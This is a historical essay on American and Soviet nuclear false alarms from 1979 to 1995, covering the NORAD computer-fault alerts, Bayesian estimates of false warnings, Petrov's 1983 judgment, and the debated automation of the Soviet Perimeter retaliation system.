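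Brown, by then Carter's defense secretary, made a different argument after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. He told Carter to expect more false alarms, but said that the people reading the data left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." Those people can catch an error only if they have time to compare one sensor's data with another's, and a shorter missile flight gives them less time.

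## American false alarms, 1979 and 1980

Between November 9, 1979, and June 6, 1980, screens at American command posts falsely showed a Soviet missile attack on four days. Test data caused the first alarm, and investigators blamed the other three on a faulty part in a computer at NORAD. Officers recognized all four alarms as false, but on three of those days military aircraft started their engines or took off before the alarm was over.

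### How officers checked a warning

The American system relied on independent confirmation. Satellites could detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and ground radars could detect the missiles themselves a few minutes later, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not have affected the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the data reached four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and a new type of coastal radar sent their data directly to all four. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analyzed everything and sent its results to the rest. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's picture of a submarine attack with data directly from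 the sensors.

If something looked threatening, the posts held a telephone conference. The lowest level, a missile display conference, involved only duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started measures to protect aircraft and command posts. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

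The duty officers had plenty of practice because the satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, also picked up other sources of heat. In the 18 months to June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America, and four events led to a threat assessment.

Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined one of these calls at four in the morning on October 3, 1979. A West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the last four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up a rocket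 fragment that was about to fall out of orbit.

### November 9, 1979

Five weeks later, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. Pentagon briefers told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and had "inexplicably" reached the warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD officials had already seen the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but they did not get the money.

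NORAD sent up ten fighters. The president's airborne command post, a converted airliner from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him or the secretary of defense.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Brown's explanation to Carter, which had reached the White House that month. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars tracked no missiles and the satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and officers judged the attack false in "less than six minutes."

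A collection that the National Security Archive published in 2020 seems to contradict this, but its headline is probably missing the word "no." The headline states that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, which would mean that Brown gave the president a seriously misleading account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time NORAD needed to become confident that "no strategic attack was underway." A finding that an attack was real should also have led to a conference with the president, which never happened. If the headline is wrong, the accounts differ only on whether the time was six minutes or eight, which still matters because a president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

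Accounts also differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear unit received orders to raise its alert level. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains who received a warning of a massive strike, strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared mentally to launch. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Crews may have received the warning without a formal order to change their alert level, which would reconcile Brown's account with the 2000 paper's but not with Kimball's.

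The official version had at least one error. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram on how to brief the NATO allies, attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter within a week that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger." He worried particularly about press reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary at the time. Odom treated the message as propaganda and urged a sharp reply in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. Washington replied in December that the Soviet complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could hardly blame Moscow for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed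 him.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, published the best-known story about these alarms in his 1996 memoir. As Brzezinski told it to him, Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles in flight. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and told Odom to call back with confirmation. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

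In 2012, the National Security Archive dated the call to November 9, 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The details fit June better. The first false display that night appeared at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and later 2,020, which together come close to the number in the story. But Gates blamed the alarm on an exercise tape, which was part of the November incident. He or Brzezinski may have combined the two nights.

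Odom's notes give a more basic reason for doubt. Under White House rules of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference reached only a communications duty officer. The national security adviser was to join at the next level of conference, which nobody ever convened. Odom had arranged for the switchboard to alert him earlier. After the October alarm, he told Brzezinski that the switchboard could have connected him and the president instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data.

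Odom also took part in the June 3 conference, and wrote afterward, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." If he was writing to Brzezinski, as he did about other alarms, it would be an odd thing to tell a man he had telephoned three times that night. Odom could still have called him outside the formal system. But a story recorded 16 years later, with an uncertain date, is weak evidence that Carter was one minute from having to decide.

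### June 3 and 6, 1980

The next series of alarms began on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Maryland center's display showed 9,000. Nobody took action, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The longest alarm came on June 3. The table combines times from Hart and Goldwater, Brown's memorandum to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), and a chronology that NORAD prepared that July. The accounts differ slightly, so some times are approximate.

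| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds. SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 4 | SAC has the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
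| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD issues a formal finding that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
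| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD said four times that there was no attack, first when SAC initially telephoned. Shortly after the first conference opened, a display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed, though nobody had reported an explosion.

NORAD's own screens never showed the false attack. Its computers constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A part in the device that composed them began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the other posts received what looked like attack reports. The information on NORAD's screens came by a different route, and its officers couldn't see what their computer was sending to the other posts. When SAC called about 200 missiles, they could only answer that their screens showed none.

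To find the fault, NORAD returned its system to the June 3 configuration. It had also added a program to block false messages, but when the error returned on the afternoon of June 6, the program failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the Maryland center's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not raise this alarm to the level of a threat assessment, and the president's airborne command post did not move.

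Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit. Hart and Goldwater accepted this finding, but there was some reason for doubt. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not reproduce the circuit's failure in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig, who reconstructed the June alarms from declassified records, adds that random 2s do not explain a display of 9,000 missiles or of six.

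The circuit was only part of the problem. If the test message had used a different format, a few wrong digits could not have turned it into a report of 200 missiles. A standard error check might also have caught the wrong digits. NORAD changed the format, added the check and installed a display of its outgoing messages. By September, it also had the first part of a separate test center, the kind of facility it had failed to get before the November alarm.

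### Why the alert continued

The June 3 alert lasted 33 minutes, although according to Hart and Goldwater all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and each post was seeing different numbers.

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, whether or not anyone believed the attack was real. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defense secretary explained that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air but now kept them on the ground, so it had to react to every warning, however unlikely. Starting the engines did little harm, but SAC could have lost the bombers if it had waited for certainty. SAC had followed the same rule on the night of March 14, when the Soviets launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training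 exercise and one possible path included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began.

Hart and Goldwater reported that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference on June 3 "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also set off protective measures, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the data false. It stayed up for several hours. The president's plane had begun to taxi at the start of the alarm, but a senior watch officer told it to hold, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

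Podvig thinks the senators were far too generous. He sees no good reason to have convened the threat assessment conference, or even the lower-level one, if everyone already disbelieved the data. He suggests that the officers' checklists had no option for saying that they distrusted the display but did not know why it was behaving that way, and that the officers did not feel free to invent one.

False data also kept arriving. On June 6, officers closed their conference four minutes after the first display, but SAC kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes. It ended the alert only three minutes after the false indications stopped. SAC had apparently been waiting for them to stop, even though everyone already knew they were false.

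Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real warning. An officer who learns to dismiss strange displays quickly will be slower to react if an enemy learns to produce them.

After June, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. The Pentagon also required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions. Other parts of the new procedure are still secret. The government released the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025 but withheld the text after the words "It was made clear that."

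### The chance that a displayed attack was real

An officer who sees missiles on a screen has to consider how often the screen is wrong and how likely an attack was before the warning appeared. There were four false displays in 30 weeks, a rate of almost seven a year. NORAD spokesmen had estimated two or three computer errors of this kind a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The other numbers in this calculation are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Assume that a real attack would always appear on the screen, and that the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, or about 0.0000192 a week. The chance that a display is real is the rate of true displays divided by the rate of all displays:

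0.0000192 / (0.0000192 + 0.133) ≈ 0.00014, or about 1 in 7,000

Now suppose the same display appears during a crisis, in a week when the chance of an attack is 10%:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.133) ≈ 0.43, or 43%

The computer is equally reliable in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what the officer believed before looking at the screen, so a government that overestimates its enemy's hostility will also put too much trust in a false alarm.

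If a second sensor confirms every real attack but only one false alarm in 1,000, confirmed false displays fall to 0.000133 a week.

| Evidence | Quiet week | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| One display | about 1 in 7,000 | 43% |
| One display, confirmed by a second sensor | 13% | 99.9% |

In a quiet week, even two sensors that both report an attack are more likely to be wrong than right. In the crisis week, the probability that the attack is real is 99.9%, but only if the sensors' errors are independent. If a shared fault, such as test data reaching both displays, makes the second sensor wrongly confirm one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, that probability falls to 88%. A president who retaliates then has a 12% chance of starting the war.

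In November and June the officers had evidence against an attack, because the sensors showed nothing. If working sensors would miss one mass attack in 100, an attack that appears on the display but not on the sensors has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of being real in a quiet week, so the officers were right to be confident that the alarms were false. In the crisis week, the same evidence would still leave a chance of about 1 in 130. That might be high enough to justify starting bomber engines, but it would be far too low to justify launching missiles.

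### Brown's confidence in people

Brown distinguished between the machines and the people who used them. In early June he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and called the situation "very serious." A week later, he suggested telling the public that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. In the State Department memorandum *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) took a similar view, comparing the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in a decision to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in "no way" come close to nuclear war.

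The record partly supports Brown. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers considered 147 possible threats and never mistakenly brought in the president. But a process that let through one false alarm in 100 would still have about a 23% chance of handling 147 cases without such a mistake. At the rate of those 18 months, that process would bring a false alarm to a president about once a year. The record is too short to establish the much lower error rate required by Brown's promise to catch every false alert.

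Sagan's objection draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." In this theory, serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Extra safety devices do not always help, because each one adds new interactions.

The alarms fit the theory well. The test messages that NORAD constantly sent to make its communications more dependable became the source of the false attack warnings. NORAD's attempt to reproduce the fault put bomber crews on alert a second time. The coupling was tight in places, since a conference called to end an alarm automatically sent an aircraft into the air. The coupling between the alarm and any nuclear weapon was much looser, because officers had time to talk and only the president could order a launch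 in response. A president prepared to launch on warning would have had much less time to talk.

According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also argued that if the Soviets had been testing missiles during one of the alarms, or if there had been a political crisis, American officers might have launched their bombers or done something worse. A missile test during an alarm is easy to imagine, since the Soviet launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the June alarms. It would have removed the officers' best evidence that the alarm was false, because the sensors would have detected real missiles. Sagan added that officials who blame a cheap circuit or a careless technician learn little about the design that turned a small fault into an alert.

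Podvig is more doubtful about the people. The officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but they still gave weight to a display of random numbers. He concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little if the procedures are based on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute, because that assumption also shapes what the officers regard as sound judgment. He then imagines an AI system's assessment in place of the numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if the people there did not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

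As Brown said, people stopped these alarms, but Podvig is right that they were slow to do so. Both judgments rest on unusually easy cases, in which the false numbers were erratic, working sensors detected no attack, and no crisis gave anyone a strong reason to expect war.

The senators wanted to keep deciding whether an attack was under way separate from responding to it. Odom wanted to remove the time pressure. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they began. He urged Carter to build a command system that could survive an attack and respond at a time of the president's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD." The false alarms added to the administration's concern about command and warning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State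 Department's published records. Carter signed new directives on the survival of the government and on nuclear targeting that summer.

None of these measures dealt with how the Soviets might interpret the alerts. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American bombers preparing to fly and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

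## Soviet false alarms and the Perimeter system, 1974 to 1995

Soviet warning centers had false alarms too. On September 26, 1983, a satellite system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. After the Cold War he became famous as the man who saved the world. Whether he did depends on how Soviet leaders would have responded if they had believed the warning, and on whether a machine could have responded without them. Soviet engineers had been working on the Perimeter retaliation system since 1974.

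### Soviet policy on launch on warning

In the late 1960s rival Soviet design bureaus argued so bitterly over which missiles to build that people called the dispute the "small civil war." Each bureau's missile suited a different plan for nuclear war, and the government set up a commission to choose between them. Podvig reports that the commission recommended absorbing an American attack and then retaliating with whatever survived. Officials considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far outside its borders, so it would have detected incoming warheads too late for a considered decision. Satellites could later confirm an attack but added little time.

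The launch procedure reflected this choice. In peacetime the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would arrange a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals called Cheget, the Soviet nuclear briefcases. This command opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The leaders would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even after an explosion they could decide not to retaliate. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defense official whom Podvig interviewed, said they might have treated a single missile, or even a single detonation, as an accident.

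Some of Khromov's contemporaries gave a different account. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that the main objective had been a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected." His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). According to Korobushin, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, and a launch order would reach every site in 13 seconds. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide and the silos needed another minute to fire, less than three minutes would remain. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would have eliminated that margin.

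Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could survive an attack and respond. However, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that Premier Alexei Kosygin had banned even discussion of such a strike, though preemption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

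Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between what the equipment could do and what the leaders planned to do. Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union had the technical means to launch on warning, but thinks its leaders would have considered doing so extremely risky. Translation also contributes to the disagreement, because Korobushin's term, "retaliatory-meeting strike," can mean launching during an attack, after the first warheads have exploded but before the rest arrive. The Soviet Union began preparing for that option in the early 1980s by hardening its missiles and silos. Podvig's account fits the known procedure better, but both sides rely mainly on interviews and memoirs.

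### Errors in the 1970s

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one obeyed. Officers at the others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure, whereas machines with the same instructions would all have obeyed. The officers' skepticism prevented a needless alert, but it also showed that nearly every center could disregard an order, which conflicts with the "always" demand.

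On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, a crew was using the path of an American missile for calibration, and a computer processed it as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the procedure for retaliation.

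### September 26, 1983

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, the command center for a satellite system called Oko. The Soviet military had accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier, and seven of its satellites were operating. A computer analyzed their data and determined whether they had detected a launch. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the chief designers wanted as much automation as possible. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion.

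That night the computer reported one missile launch and, within minutes, four more. These reports triggered a "missile attack" warning, which went automatically to the command center of the early-warning army and apparently on through the Air Defense Forces to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellites' visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the army command center that he believed the alarm was false.

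Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and he could not have kept the warning from his superiors, because the computer had already sent it to them. He could only tell them whether he believed it. Three levels of command were above his, and only the highest could decide to act.

According to Podvig, Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a year of severe tension, and did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened.

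Popular accounts add that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. By Korobushin's figures, however, radar would not have detected the missiles until about 16 minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar track before then gave Petrov no reason to doubt the satellites. Radar was more useful to his superiors, who could have waited for it. The visual picture was only a partial check, since it came from the same satellites as the computer's data.

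An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. In one respect, Petrov's case was harder than the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the sensor had detected something real. During the American alarms, officers could see that working sensors had detected nothing.

His argument about the number of missiles was sensible but not foolproof. A country planning to destroy its enemy's forces would probably fire hundreds, but a strike meant only to kill the leadership could begin with a handful. Soviet officials greatly feared such a strike in 1983.

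NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says Petrov may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical Russian account, dates the story's popularity in the Western media to 1993. Podvig thinks Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, but that they would probably have reached it anyway. He has found no sign that the General Staff considered acting. If the General Staff had believed the warning, the leadership could at most have sent the preliminary command, and no missile would have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

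This is convincing if Soviet leaders would have followed the procedure, but Korobushin's testimony leaves some doubt about that. Petrov could not know what his superiors would do. He still deserves credit for contradicting a computer whose designers trusted it more than they trusted its operators.

Ryabikhin writes that the designers later removed the visual channel. An operator could still report that a warning was wrong and argue for blocking it, but would no longer have the picture that had helped Petrov make his case.

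### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than any the site had launched before. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, which allowed a Russian radar near Olenegorsk to detect it. The warning system apparently generated an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew.

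The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his military commanders during the incident. The popular version, in which Russia came within minutes of a nuclear launch, rests largely on this statement. Podvig doubts the statement. He reports that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. In the first news report, the Interfax agency said that missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

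Even if Yeltsin did use the briefcase, no account suggests that he sent the preliminary command. A single rocket might still have seemed more threatening than Petrov's reasoning implied. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for RAND, writes that Russian officials apparently worried about a single high-altitude explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable their electronics. Such a blast could have been the start of a larger attack. After the incident, Norway changed how it notified other countries of launches.

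### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet plan was to wait for explosions before retaliating, but the first ones might kill everyone who could order retaliation. Fear of this grew in the early 1980s, as the United States prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department regarded these years as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

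Soviet engineers also followed the example of the American airborne command posts. Korobushin said that in 1977 the Soviets developed "a similar but better system," which used rockets instead of aircraft.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave the first detailed public description in *The New York Times*. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system, later described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose findings appear in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). Together with Podvig's study, these accounts give the following sequence:

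1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system. Podvig identifies this step with the preliminary command. Blair describes a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that normally keep lower units from firing.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks whether it can still reach the political leadership and the General Staff.
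4. If it cannot, authority to order a launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The bunker sends a launch order through a buried radio antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
6. The rockets fly across the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which can launch without any action by their own crews.

The command rockets had to survive a nuclear attack. Korobushin said their silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary Soviet missile silos could.

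On November 13, 1984, the General Staff tested the chain. It activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the station sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy nuclear missile, in Kazakhstan. About 40 minutes after the command rocket launched, the SS-18 left its silo and flew toward a test area in Kamchatka. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) notes that Western satellites observed both launches, but no one saw much significance in them.

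The test showed that a rocket could deliver a launch order over a great distance. No nuclear weapon exploded, so it could not test whether the sensors would recognize a real attack. According to Ryabikhin, the Russian Defense Ministry's website lists 1986 as the year the system entered service.

### How automatic was it?

Blair gave the most alarming account, writing that after activation "only a small team" had to be present to carry out mechanical procedures and everything else was fully automated. He based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said American officials had corroborated key details. The Independent reported that specialists consulted at the time thought his claim unlikely but possible.

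In Yarynich's version, people kept the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman reached a similar conclusion in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, which the Federation of American Scientists cites for its description of Perimeter as "partially automated." Sources that agree on human control disagree about how many people held it. In an account retold by Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow had to check that the leadership had switched the system on, that communications had failed, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Thompson's sources said one man held the authority.

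Soviet officials also considered removing the officers. Korobushin said in December 1992 that a fully automatic system called the Dead Hand was already in place but would be switched on only in a crisis, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button." Kataev described a similar system. Rijmenants (2010), summarizing one of Kataev's interviews, writes that the automatic trigger worked only after decision-makers had unblocked it.

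Surikov contradicted them nine months later. He said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that the director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself, and it "was never realized." General Andrian Danilevich, Akhromeev's assistant for doctrine, also said the military had judged such systems too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them.

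Korobushin therefore told the Americans about a working system that, according to its designer, he had helped to stop. He may have used "Dead Hand" loosely to mean the command rockets, or he may have wanted his former enemies to think Russian retaliation was certain. The interview summaries can't settle the matter, because the researchers wrote both from notes. They usually tried to question people alone, but they interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so the two men's accounts may not be independent.

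An internal Central Committee document from 1985 is better evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if the military had already deployed such a system, so the document supports Surikov's and Danilevich's accounts. Podvig (2006), who published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

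| Claim | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Command rockets could relay a launch order | The test of November 1984, which American intelligence tracked |
| Officials proposed a fully automatic version but had not adopted it by 1985 | An internal Soviet document, supported by two witnesses |
| Officers in a bunker made the final decision | Testimony, chiefly Yarynich's |
| An automatic trigger was in place but switched off in peacetime | Testimony from Korobushin and Kataev, which Surikov and Danilevich contradict |

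The practical difference between Blair's version and Yarynich's depends on whether the officers could refuse to launch. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom they had. If their orders were to launch once three conditions were met, they would have functioned much like another component of the machine. But most of the command centers that received the mistaken alert order in the 1970s did not obey it, and an officer in the bunker could at least question why he had felt only one explosion.

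Because officers made the decision, Perimeter closely resembled American pre-delegation. Blair compared the two, writing that the American arrangement had "less technical gadgetry" and spread launch authority more widely. But Eisenhower's commanders had large staffs and several sources of information, while the officers in the Soviet bunker were probably much more junior and would have known little beyond what their instruments showed.

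### Did Perimeter make leaders more patient?

Defenders of the design say it made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake. A leader who expects the first strike to kill him has a strong reason to fire as soon as a warning arrives. If he knows that others can retaliate after his death, he can activate the system and wait to see whether the attack is real. Barrett suggests that Soviet generals may have been Perimeter's most important audience, because confidence in the system gave them an alternative to striking first or launching on warning. He cites Blair's later work for the view that such a system could be less dangerous than launch on warning.

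The logic is sound within limits, because a false alarm alone could not set off Perimeter. A launch would require a real or apparent nuclear explosion, a loss of contact with Moscow, and officers willing to proceed.

How much Perimeter helped depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. If Podvig is right, they had decided to wait for explosions long before the system existed, so Perimeter made an existing policy safer to follow but did not replace a more dangerous one. If Korobushin and Surikov are right that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning or strike first, Perimeter could have removed much more danger. But Surikov, who designed part of the system, also said that knowledgeable leaders doubted that Soviet communications and missiles would survive an attack, and leaders with such doubts would have had little reason to wait.

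The rockets could also speed up a launch. According to Rijmenants, living leaders could fire them from the center if they detected an attack and had no time for the normal procedure. A president or general secretary who panicked could therefore have launched hastily using the same equipment that was supposed to let him wait.

No known crisis has tested the claim. Perimeter cannot explain Soviet restraint in September 1983, because the test of the command rockets came 14 months later. The system was in service by 1995, but nobody has reported that Yeltsin activated it or that it influenced his thinking.

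### What could trigger it by mistake

Barrett lists what would have to happen for Perimeter to start a war by accident. The system must be operational, the leadership must have activated it, the system must detect a false sign of attack, and the operator must let the launch proceed. One possible false sign is a meteor. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least one kiloton, and one such explosion, detected by American satellites in October 1990, was at first mistaken for a possible nuclear event.

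A rough calculation suggests that this danger is small. The area within 100 kilometers of Moscow is about 31,400 square kilometers, or 0.006% of the earth's surface. At eight explosions a year, one would occur above that area about once in 2,000 years. The system would also have to be active at that moment, communications would have to fail, and the sensors would have to miss the absence of nuclear radiation.

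A real nuclear explosion that was not an American attack is a more serious problem. One bomb in Moscow could meet both of the system's main conditions, and so defeat both safeguards, by setting off the sensors and cutting the lines to the leadership. Barrett imagines terrorists exploding a bomb near Washington and another near Moscow during a crisis between the two countries. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, his instruments confirm it, and nobody answers his calls. He has about an hour to decide and no way to learn that Washington has also been hit. An attack by a third country, such as China, could put him in the same position.

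As Khromov said, a living Soviet leader might have treated one explosion as an accident. Perimeter passed that choice to people with much less information. The American orders that Johnson revised in 1968 had a similar fault, because they required a full response to an attack of any size.

A false alarm could also contribute to a launch without directly causing it. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending the preliminary command was not especially high, because the command did not fire anything, though it did authorize the reserve command post to act if the other conditions were met. If Perimeter had been working in 1983 and the leaders had believed the false satellite warning caused by sunlight on clouds, they could have sent the command and removed one of the system's safeguards.

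Officials often described the system as safe because it stayed off except in a crisis. But Kataev's department thought the crisis of the early 1980s had lasted for years. Leaving the system on for that long would give it far more opportunities to go wrong. It would also be most dangerous when leaders already expected an attack and officers were least likely to doubt that one was happening.

### A secret deterrent

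Unlike Kahn's doomsday machine, Perimeter could not deter an American attack while its existence was secret. The 1985 document shows that at least one Soviet official, Belyakov, understood this. He proposed activating the automatic system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary." The idea did not win enough support among the leadership.

American officials seem to have known very little about Perimeter. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system while preparing his 2009 article, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

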